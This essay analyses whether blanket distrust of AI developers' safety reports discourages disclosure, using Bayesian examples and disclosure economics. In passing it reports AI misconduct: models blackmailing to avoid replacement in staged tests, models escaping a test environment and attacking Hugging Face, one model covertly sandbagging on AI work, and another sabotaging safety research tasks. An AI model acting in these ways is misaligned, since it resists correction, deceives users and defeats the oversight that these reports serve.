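# Does Blanket Skepticism of AI Developers' Safety Claims Discourage Disclosure?

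## The charge that distrust makes developers say less

Most of what the public knows about the safety of advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card. It describes the model's capabilities, the safety tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) explains that the tests cover risks such as whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or a biological attack. System cards have grown much longer. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the assessment grew from six pages in the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024, to more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which included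 an analysis by a psychologist.

Some developers also publish risk reports, which give the company's own view of the dangers its models pose, and some publish accounts of incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI published its findings on a July incident in which models it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's safety claims, since the developer sells the product it is describing. But several writers have charged that this doubt discourages disclosure. They argue that if nobody believes a company's favorable findings and everybody punishes it for unfavorable ones, the company does better by saying less, which leaves the doubters knowing less than before.

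### What outsiders can check

Some statements in a system card are checkable claims, which the developer publishes with enough evidence or access for outsiders to test them, but many are not. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares Anthropic's 2026 card for these two Claude models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Simula also objected that Anthropic gave little emphasis to a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, placing it under a reassuring headline. The institute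 had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions under which a company ran a test, whether the result generalizes, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Bringing in outside evaluators does not by itself rule out softened or withheld findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found none that commits to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression.

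*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results on tests of dangerous capabilities indicated safety, even though their models often appeared to do well on those tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

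Developers can do better than this when they choose to. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with evaluation details. Makers of such tools had long resisted calls for evidence that the tools work. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the release because it gave people working in child safety, for the first time, the information they needed to use such a system well and improve on it.

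### Who reads the reports

System cards have several kinds of readers, who want different things from them. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of benchmark scores, which a researcher or a customer may find useful but an investor or a policymaker will probably get little from. The developer's competitors are among the keenest readers. Cotra, who has worked on investigations at the evaluation organization METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who study one another's system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share such details in private, so they share them mainly through public documents.

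Customers and journalists read system cards with other questions in mind. In June 2026 they learned from the Fable 5 system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some work on advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Critics replied that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't (Fortune, 2026). On June 11, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible.

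Journalists look for gaps as well. When OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the main findings and what the company had still not disclosed. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the new details scary but thought the limits of the outside investigation were worse.

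*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rely on private reports to regulators as well as public safety frameworks. Courts may also read what developers disclose. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) raises the worry that people will interpret a risk the developer documented as evidence of negligence, which would make a candid card a legal liability.

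### Blanket and graded skepticism

Nearly everyone who reads these documents gives their claims somewhat less weight because of who makes them. The charge depends on whether this discount varies.

Blanket skepticism means discounting every safety claim a developer makes equally heavily, whatever the evidence. Graded skepticism means discounting a claim less when it is easier to check or goes against the developer's interest. Suppose a company reports that its model refused nearly all dangerous requests in a test. A graded skeptic asks whether the company published the requests and whether anyone outside has rerun them, while a blanket skeptic discounts the result heavily either way. If the company instead reports that its model failed the test, the graded skeptic mostly believes it, because a company has little reason to invent a failure.

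In the May 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally left a dataset out of training, and that early versions of the model had gone along with harmful instructions, even planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic considered the omission one of several causes. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the episode, including the admission, was on balance a reason to trust the company more. The same Simula review that faulted Anthropic's card also found it more informative than its rivals' cards on how the model compares with competitors and on test material that had leaked into training data. Brundage and colleagues propose a formal grading system, with four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, which nobody can yet carry out, the auditor could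 rule out serious deception.

Most experts who write critically about system cards are not blanket skeptics. Blanket skepticism is easier to find among ordinary users, who provoked the best-known statements of the charge.

### The charge

Those statements date from the release of Claude Opus 4, a model that often resorted to blackmail in a staged test. Anthropic ran the test and reported the result itself, and received a lot of abuse on social media for doing so. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a Fortune newsletter, praised the openness but asked whether it would backfire. Goldman wrote that other companies seemed likely to become "less forthcoming" about their own models to avoid the same treatment.

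Others were blunter. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, said in a reaction collected by thezvi that the discussion was punishing Anthropic for releasing full safety tests, and that "now more labs will hide results." David Manheim said that if only one car company publicly tracked how many people its cars killed or injured, it would look monstrously unsafe but would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down. One user punished Anthropic's disclosure directly by announcing a switch to other providers, while conceding that they might have the same problem: "I only KNOW about Anthropic, hence my decision to avoid them."

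Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who seldom defends AI companies, made the most careful version of this charge. He argued that critics should not attack a company for voluntarily raising an alarm. Nobody yet knew how to train the odd behavior out of a model, he reasoned, so anger could only teach Anthropic to hide what it saw. He wanted critics to direct their anger at OpenAI instead, for failing either to find similar results or to report them, because that would push OpenAI to look harder. Once a government-appointed observer reports results without needing companies' consent, he held, critics may blame a company freely because it can no longer withhold the results.

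*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that decision-makers at AI developers may have reasons to withhold safety research, including bad publicity. For example, a company might look bad if it published a paper describing a problem without a solution, or a safety technique it had decided it couldn't afford to use. The essay acknowledges that it is speculative in places and that more mundane causes, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably account for most of what goes unpublished. It also does not blame skeptical readers as such; the complaint that the press had "punished" Anthropic for its openness comes from a reader's comment below the essay.

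Even people who want outsiders to scrutinize system cards much harder can accept a version of the charge. If a developer that publishes a shoddy card meets more hostility than one that publishes none, both learn that openness is a mistake. The remedy on this view is to keep criticizing the shoddy card, but to add each time that the other developer has not said whether it made the same error, and to press it for an answer.

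The charge is strong. Under blanket skepticism, a developer gets no more credit for a careful, well-documented safety result than for a slogan, so it has no reason to pay for the documentation. Its admissions still count against it in full. A company in that position would be foolish to run thorough tests, let alone publish the results.

The charge contains two complaints. One is that distrust is unfair. Anthropic's defenders said this in 2025 when they pointed out that testers had quickly coaxed similar behavior from OpenAI's and xAI's models, while only Anthropic took the blame. The other is that distrust is self-defeating, because it leaves skeptics with less information. Distrust may be fair, given a developer's record, and still lead that developer to stop disclosing, or it may be unfair but do no harm because the developer publishes anyway. We therefore need to know how reliable developers'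 claims are to judge the first complaint, and how developers respond to distrust to judge the second.

### Four premises

The claim of self-defeat rests on four premises:

- Favorable reports, in which a developer states that a test or safeguard went well, earn it little.
- Readers punish unfavorable reports, in which a developer states that its own model or process failed or misbehaved.
- Silence is cheap.
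- Developers respond to these incentives.

All four have to hold, at least roughly. None is obviously true, and none is obviously false.

The charge assumes that a favorable report earns a developer little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts, but does not measure, that developers that describe how they use and safeguard models internally will win more trust than developers that say nothing. The praise from Rodriguez and colleagues is firmer evidence, since these independent researchers credited OpenAI within days, although they did so for evaluation details. The assumption looks more plausible for favorable reports that nobody can check.

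It is easy to give examples of developers being punished for unfavorable reports, but hard to measure the punishment. The disclosure penalty is the loss a developer suffers because it published something, beyond what it would have suffered by staying silent. People who are angry at a company after a disclosure may be angry about what it disclosed. Readers of *On closed-door AI safety research* disagreed about one such case. One thought Anthropic was presenting Claude's readiness to report its users as a desired feature, which would make it reasonable to vilify the company. Another replied that Anthropic had listed the behavior among its concerns in the system card. The hidden restriction in Fable 5 raises the same difficulty. Customers objected to the restriction, but they might have been angrier if they had discovered it without Anthropic's help. In that case, some of what Anthropic suffered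 was not a disclosure penalty.

How much silence hurts a developer depends on who notices it. Goldman worries about the backlash but also argues that hiding test results will breed mistrust and slow the adoption of AI, which would hurt developers. A missing system card is easy to spot, and critics had already complained when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Selective disclosure, the practice of publishing good results and withholding bad ones, is harder to notice because a result left out of a long card leaves no visible gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively and treats this as a general problem of governing by information, one that outside audits and independent benchmarks can reduce.

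Testimony on whether developers respond to incentives is mixed. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, described pushback there on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research on such risks, but that others might feel more pressure. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of releasing papers that reflect badly on its Gemini models. A prominent Anthropic staff member described a policy of publishing safety research even where it hurts the company commercially, but noted that not everything is published. These accounts all appear in *On closed-door AI safety research*. They are anecdotal, and some are anonymous. People who design outside reviews do seem to assume that developers respond to incentives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier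 AI* (2026), on placing outside assessors inside AI companies, suggests that developers may be more willing to host assessors who publish less, or nothing.

The people who discount developers' good news are often not the people who punish them for bad news. Researchers do much of the careful discounting, while customers and social media users do most of the punishing, and courts could do so too. Greater trust among researchers would therefore not have kept the customer who left Anthropic.

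### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises fit together. Suppose a developer runs many safety tests, and 70% of the results are good. The developer gains 10 arbitrary units from each good result that readers believe and loses 8 from each bad result that is published.

Consider a developer that commits in advance to publishing every result, where 70% of results are good and 30% are bad. If readers believe its good news, each good result gains it 10 and each bad one loses it 8, for an average gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6 per result. If readers instead discount good news by 90% but still fully believe bad news, a good result gains it only 1. Publishing everything then gives the developer an average loss of 1.7 per result (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.7).

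Even with a 90% discount, whether the developer should disclose depends on the penalty for silence. With no penalty, the developer does better to say nothing, since silence yields 0 and disclosure yields −1.7 per result. If customers or regulators penalize silence by 3 per result, it does better to disclose. The two choices are equal at a penalty of 1.7.

The size of the discount also matters. If silence carries no penalty, a developer still gains by publishing everything until the discount reaches about 66%. If graded skeptics cut their discount to 20% for claims they can check, a developer that makes its results checkable gains 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 per result. That is 4.9 more than it would get from blanket skeptics, and it could use part of the difference for the extra documentation.

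So far the example supports the charge, at least against blanket skeptics, but it rests on the assumption that the developer must publish everything or nothing. A developer that decides result by result will publish the good ones and withhold the bad.

| Policy | Readers believe good news | Readers discount good news by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 4.6 | −1.7 |
| Publish only good results | 7.0 | 0.7 |
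| Publish nothing, silence free | 0 | 0 |
| Publish nothing, silence costs 3 | −3 | −3 |

Publishing only the good results beats publishing everything by 2.4 in both columns. That margin is the loss from publishing bad news, 0.3 × 8, which does not depend on the discount. A penalty of 3 for each bad result withheld does not change the ranking either, because it is less than the 8 the developer loses by publishing one.

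If readers stopped distrusting developers altogether, a developer would have more reason to publish its good results but just as much reason to hide its bad ones, which weakens the charge. To get developers to publish bad results, something has to reduce the penalty for publishing them or increase the penalty for leaving them out.

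## How much a reader should discount an interested party's claim

A report from someone who wants a particular result is weaker evidence than the same report from someone with no stake in it, so it is not unfair for readers to discount developers' safety claims. Probability theory shows roughly how large the discount should be, and that it should differ from claim to claim, which blanket skeptics overlook.

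### The discount in numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is safe. (All the numbers here are invented.) A tester with no stake in the result examines the model and says it is safe. This tester calls safe models safe 95% of the time and wrongly calls unsafe models safe 10% of the time.

The reader can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The chance that the model is safe and the tester says so is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The chance that the model is unsafe but the tester says it is safe is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The total chance of a "safe" report is therefore 0.61, and safe models account for 0.57 of that, so the reader should now be about 93% confident that the model is safe.

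Now suppose the reader hears from the developer instead. Like the tester, the developer calls a safe model safe 95% of the time, but it also calls an unsafe model safe 70% of the time. The chance that the model is unsafe but called safe is now 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28, so the reader's confidence that the model is safe rises only to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.28), or 67%.

The developer is as good as the tester at recognizing safe models. But the developer's claim that a model is safe is weaker evidence, because the developer would probably call an unsafe model safe too.

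Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that developers who exaggerate don't always mean to deceive, since it is hard to know how well a model performs. One of its examples is PaLM, a Google language model that most people now think was worse for most purposes than an earlier OpenAI model. Anyone who trusted the press release would have rated PaLM too highly.

Safety tests can mislead in the same way. Zach Stein-Perlman gives an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers then repeated the tests with better elicitation, which means giving a model the tools and prompts it needs to show what it can do. On one set of tests, performance rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests were so weak that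 the company might well have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous one.

### Why an admission counts for more

Suppose instead that the developer says its model is unsafe. On the same figures, it says this about 5% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. The chance that the model is safe and the developer calls it unsafe is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The chance that the model is unsafe and the developer says so is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. The reader's confidence that the model is safe therefore falls from 60% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.12) = 20%.

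| Speaker | Calls a safe model safe | Calls an unsafe model safe | Reader's confidence after "safe" | Reader's confidence after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested tester | 95% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| Developer | 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |

The developer's claim that a model is safe raises the reader's confidence in its safety by 7 points, while an admission that it is unsafe lowers that confidence by 40. Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest. It is persuasive because the developer would rarely make it about a safe model.

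The tester's "unsafe" is even stronger evidence in this example, partly because both speakers have the same assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. A developer that expects to lose customers over a bad result will probably check it carefully before publishing. If that cut its false-alarm rate to 1%, its "unsafe" would lower the reader's confidence in the system's safety to about 5% and count for more than the tester's.

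How much weight an admission deserves depends on how often a developer would announce a bad result about a model that was fine. Critics who describe alarming findings as marketing imply that this happens often.

### The accusation that alarm is advertising

After the first blackmail test, Anthropic ran a larger study in June 2025 that put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the researchers wanted publicity. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he called the study irresponsible and said the researchers had to rework their prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result," in a scenario that made blackmail the only logical outcome. He added that a year later no examples had turned up outside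 tests.

A remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team lent this some support. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the researcher as telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the danger.

Other critics focus on the companies' general warnings. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because investors are paying for the most powerful technology in history and the claim that it could wipe out civilization makes it sound that powerful. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), noted that the two companies were issuing warnings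 just when they needed money before going public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction also draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war.

The critics have a point about the method of the blackmail tests. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the original scenario left Claude Opus 4 only two real options: accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic was open about this kind of limitation. In June, Fortune (2025) quoted the company's researchers as saying that they forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other ways out. Such a test shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would.

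Researchers have similar complaints about the wider field. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, José Orallo of Cambridge University said that AI evaluation was "in disarray." Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, lack basic scientific rigor. Krier works for a competitor of Anthropic, and Sacks opposes the slowdown that such findings might encourage, so a consistent reader will discount their claims a little too.

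A developer's motive to raise alarm matters only if it makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer profits so much from alarm that it calls 20% of its safe models unsafe, while still calling 30% of its unsafe models unsafe. A reader who was 60% confident that a model was safe would be 50% confident after the developer called it unsafe. If the developer called 30% of its safe models unsafe too, the reader would learn nothing from the claim.

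Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that warnings about AI danger are not a sales tactic. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Some people have also risked their own money to give warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. In replies to the AP, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

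Alexander makes a good case that the warnings are sincere, but Serazio already allows that they may be. Sincere people can still oversell a particular result, so Amodei's long record of worrying about AI gives us little reason to believe the blackmail tests.

How Anthropic published those tests is better evidence of its motives. One reader of Stein-Perlman's critique complained of finding only several lines about the blackmail in the system card, and Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic presumably hadn't expected the subject to get so much attention. A company planning a publicity stunt would probably have given it more space. Anthropic also released the code for the larger study, so skeptics can rerun it. The researcher's remark does show that Anthropic wanted the exercise to persuade people, which is a good reason to look hard at how it chose the scenarios.

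Readers should also give more weight to a developer's admission of carelessness than to its warning that a model is dangerously capable, because such a warning can also serve as a boast. Anthropic's admission that it had accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training, for example, will not have made anyone more eager to buy the model.

The accusation that a company's safety claims are marketing goes wrong when it covers everything the company might say. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says on the institute's website that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and is now dropping it to show that it is "open for business." Khlaaf may be right, and also makes the more concrete complaint that Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. But a reader who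 attributes both reassurance and alarm to marketing can't learn anything from what the company says, even when it is true.

### What a flat discount misses

Suppose the developer in the example publishes its test questions and lets outsiders rerun them. This makes it harder to pass off an unsafe model as safe, and the share of unsafe models it calls safe falls from 70% to 20%. When it calls a model safe, the reader should now be 88% confident that it is. A blanket skeptic still assumes the share is 70% and is only 67% confident. The skeptic gives the developer no extra credence for its better evidence, so the skeptic's belief about the model is less accurate.

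Medicine offers some evidence on whether expert readers make this mistake. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in the New England Journal of Medicine on how doctors judge trials paid for by drug companies. They wrote 27 abstracts of imaginary trials, one for each combination of three invented drugs (for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina), three levels of methodological rigor (low, medium and high) and three funding versions. The abstract named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, which funds medical research for the US government) or had no funding note. In the drug-company version, the lead author also had financial ties to the company. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 of the 503 internists the researchers approached took part, and each judged three abstracts.

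The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug when its trial was strong, but they rated company-funded trials lower whatever the design. According to figures quoted by Science-Based Medicine, the odds that a doctor would consider a company-funded trial highly rigorous were 37% lower than for a trial with no funding note. The odds of having confidence in its results were 29% lower, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. The doctors were only about half as willing to prescribe a drug based on a company-funded trial as on an NIH-funded one.

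In Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012), Kesselheim explained that the doctors downgraded high-quality and low-quality studies similarly. This is a flat discount, though a milder one than blanket skeptics apply to AI developers. A company still got more credit for running a better trial, but the better trial didn't reduce the discount for the company's involvement. With 269 doctors, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the discounts for strong and weak trials.

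The researchers worried that too much skepticism would keep good results from reaching patients. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, sided with the doctors. It argues that a company can distort a trial in ways that leave it looking rigorous. The company may never publish its negative studies, switch to an outcome measure that shows a bigger effect, or test its drug against a weak competitor. The trial is still large, randomized and blinded, and nobody reading the abstract can see the distortion.

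The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* agrees that the discount is rational if hidden problems like these are more common in company trials. But it warns that a list of scandals doesn't show that they are, or by how much. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* cites broader evidence from several studies, which found that company-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than other trials. Science-Based Medicine cites other studies that found company trials are at least as well designed as other trials.

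I think the doctors' defenders are largely right, because an abstract that describes a rigorous trial is still only the company's description. 

The doctors in Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment read descriptions of rigorous methods but had no way to check them. Readers of a system card can't check a long methods section either, so it should shrink their discount only a little, whereas a test that outsiders can rerun should shrink it a lot. The equivalent in medicine is registering a trial and its outcome measures before enrolling patients. The experiment didn't vary how much the doctors could check, so it can't show whether they would have trusted a trial more if they could check it.

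Other experiments have not found the same discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that a funding note had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found no effect of funding among Dutch psychiatrists who read about a fictitious antipsychotic, but they were more critical of the abstract when it reported a positive outcome, which fits the idea that good news deserves more suspicion than bad. Together, these experiments are weak evidence that experts apply a flat discount, and none tested readers of system cards.

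Limited evidence suggests that good documentation brings AI developers little benefit, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and the depth of its safety documentation. But the study measured depth by counting keywords, and many people who download a model may never read its model card. Many of the cards also deserve a heavy discount because their safety sections often warn only that a model "may generate harmful content," without describing any test.

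### Reading claim by claim

A reader has to assess claims one at a time to do better than a flat discount. Stein-Perlman's June 2025 critique is a good example, although developers have since replaced the models it covers. For each claim, Stein-Perlman asks what the developer tested, what the result was and why that result would indicate safety.

Google DeepMind said its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Stein-Perlman found the scores low enough to suggest that this was true, but objected that the company never said what score would have changed its mind. OpenAI made a similar claim, though one of its systems had solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, and OpenAI also didn't say what score would have worried it.

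On biological weapons, OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help but could not yet do so. Its o3 model did well on one of four reported tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, and OpenAI didn't explain how these results fit its conclusion. DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its threshold for concern but didn't say which results led to that conclusion. It also said the more capable Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, which Stein-Perlman didn't dispute. A graded skeptic would expect to find less to question in that admission about Opus 4 than in the reassurance about Sonnet 4.

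Stein-Perlman also looked at how much the scores depended on how developers ran their tests. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. In both cases, the developer's lower figure made its model look less capable, and so safer. Stein-Perlman concedes that these examples are cherry-picked, because outsiders don't have enough information for a systematic analysis.

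Few people have the time or expertise to read a system card closely, so it is reasonable, up to a point, for a customer to apply a rough discount to every claim. But customers can also rely on critics who have done the reading, and developers could make that reading easier. Stein-Perlman mainly asks developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which should take little effort.

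### Believing bad news without ranking developers by it

A developer that has always been honest may still complain that readers distrust it because of what others did. Kesselheim and colleagues blamed the doctors' distrust on well-known cases of misconduct by drug companies, and the doctors would have discounted the claims of a company with a clean record just as much. Readers who can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones have little choice but to discount both. But graded skeptics let an honest company regain their confidence by making its claims checkable. The complaint is justified against blanket skeptics, who don't allow this.

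Readers also treat a developer unfairly if they assume it has the most faults because it has published the most. Suppose one company's models have 40 serious faults, and it finds and publishes 30 of them. A rival's models have 80, and it publishes five. Anyone who counts published faults will wrongly conclude that the rival is safer.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes a 1996 study in which Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, encountered this problem in hospitals. Edmondson expected units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, investigators tracked errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated their nurse managers more highly had more detected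 errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

Staff in those units were probably more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse from one of the more punitive units recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad." For errors found only through voluntary reports, the correlation with good coaching by the nurse manager was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

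Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from those they detected. It therefore doesn't show that the open units were safer. Similarly, a developer that publishes many failures may be more careful than its rivals or may have more failures, and a reader can't tell which from the number of disclosures.

Readers of the blackmail result were right to think less of Claude Opus 4, but they had no reason to prefer a rival's model that nobody had tested in the same way. In Anthropic's larger study, all 16 models resorted to blackmail, including its competitors' models, so a customer who switched to one of those over this behavior gained nothing.

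Comparisons are fairer when a disclosure reveals something the developer chose to do. Customers who objected to the hidden restriction in Fable 5 were judging a decision Anthropic had made about its own product, and they had no particular reason to think its rivals had made the same one.

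## When distrust of silence forces firms to speak

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that distrust can force a company to disclose. If customers assume the worst about anything the company leaves out, and the company can prove what it says, then it has to tell them nearly everything. Economists call this process unraveling. Where it works, silence hurts a company even without a regulator, so the charge that skepticism discourages disclosure is wrong to assume that a distrusted company does better by keeping quiet.

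### A box of apples

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers will open the box later and hold the seller to its claim.

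Suppose the box is labeled "at least six apples." A buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. The seller can work this out too, so it states the true number.

Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a seller with no competitors whose customers have never bought from it before and never will again. Such a seller has no rivals to set itself apart from and no repeat business to lose by misleading customers. Because the argument doesn't depend on competition or repeat business, it could apply even in an industry with only a few leading companies.

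Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report each one exactly, report it vaguely or conceal it, but may not misreport it. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the whole truth would. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives must also be right on average, so the buyer's opinion is never too high either, since no low errors would offset the high ones. The salesman has therefore hidden nothing that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude to missing information "extreme skepticism."

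Suppose four firms sell products worth 100, 75, 50 and 25. Customers know these four values but not which firm has which. If no firm publishes anything, customers will pay each firm the average, 62.5. The firms with products worth 100 and 75 can get more by proving it, so they publish. Customers now know that the two remaining products are worth 50 and 25, and will pay only 37.5 for either. The firm whose product is worth 50 then publishes too. That leaves only the firm whose product is worth 25, and customers will value it at 25 whether the firm publishes or not.

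The firm worth 50 matters most for the charge. Its product is below average, so it would prefer to stay silent and be grouped with better firms. It publishes its mediocre result because the better firms have already published theirs, and customers would otherwise assume its product was even worse. Customers don't need to trust any firm's good intentions for this to happen, because they believe proof and treat its absence as bad news.

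In Milgrom's example, a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and a buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Readers of system cards can reason the same way. Anthropic never said which results put Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for concern about biological weapons, so a reader reasoning this way would guess that the model fell only just below it. The guess may be unfair, but Anthropic could correct it by publishing and explaining the scores.

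This kind of reader would also change the earlier example, in which a developer withheld a bad result because it would lose 8 units by publishing it and only 3 by withholding it. If readers treat a missing result as the worst possible one, the developer also loses at least 8 units by withholding it, so it gains nothing by hiding the result.

### Claims nobody can prove

Unraveling stops at once if firms can't prove what they say. In the four-firm example, every firm would claim to be worth 100. Customers would ignore the claims and keep paying 62.5, so the best firm would have no way to stand out.

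Grossman's example of an unprovable claim is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." The patient can't check this, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. The doctor could explain the evidence, but the patient might need years of medical training to follow it. The patient can, however, check which medical school the doctor attended or how many malpractice suits the doctor faces. A company that calls its safeguards "robust" is making a claim like the ulcer doctor's, while one that publishes its test questions and lets outsiders rerun them is closer to the seller of apples, whose claim buyers can check.

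Unprovable claims can still carry a little information if the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer wants readers to rate its model exactly 10 points too high, because a bigger exaggeration would eventually hurt it. The developer can't credibly state an exact score, because it would add 10 points, readers would learn to subtract them, and it would then add more.

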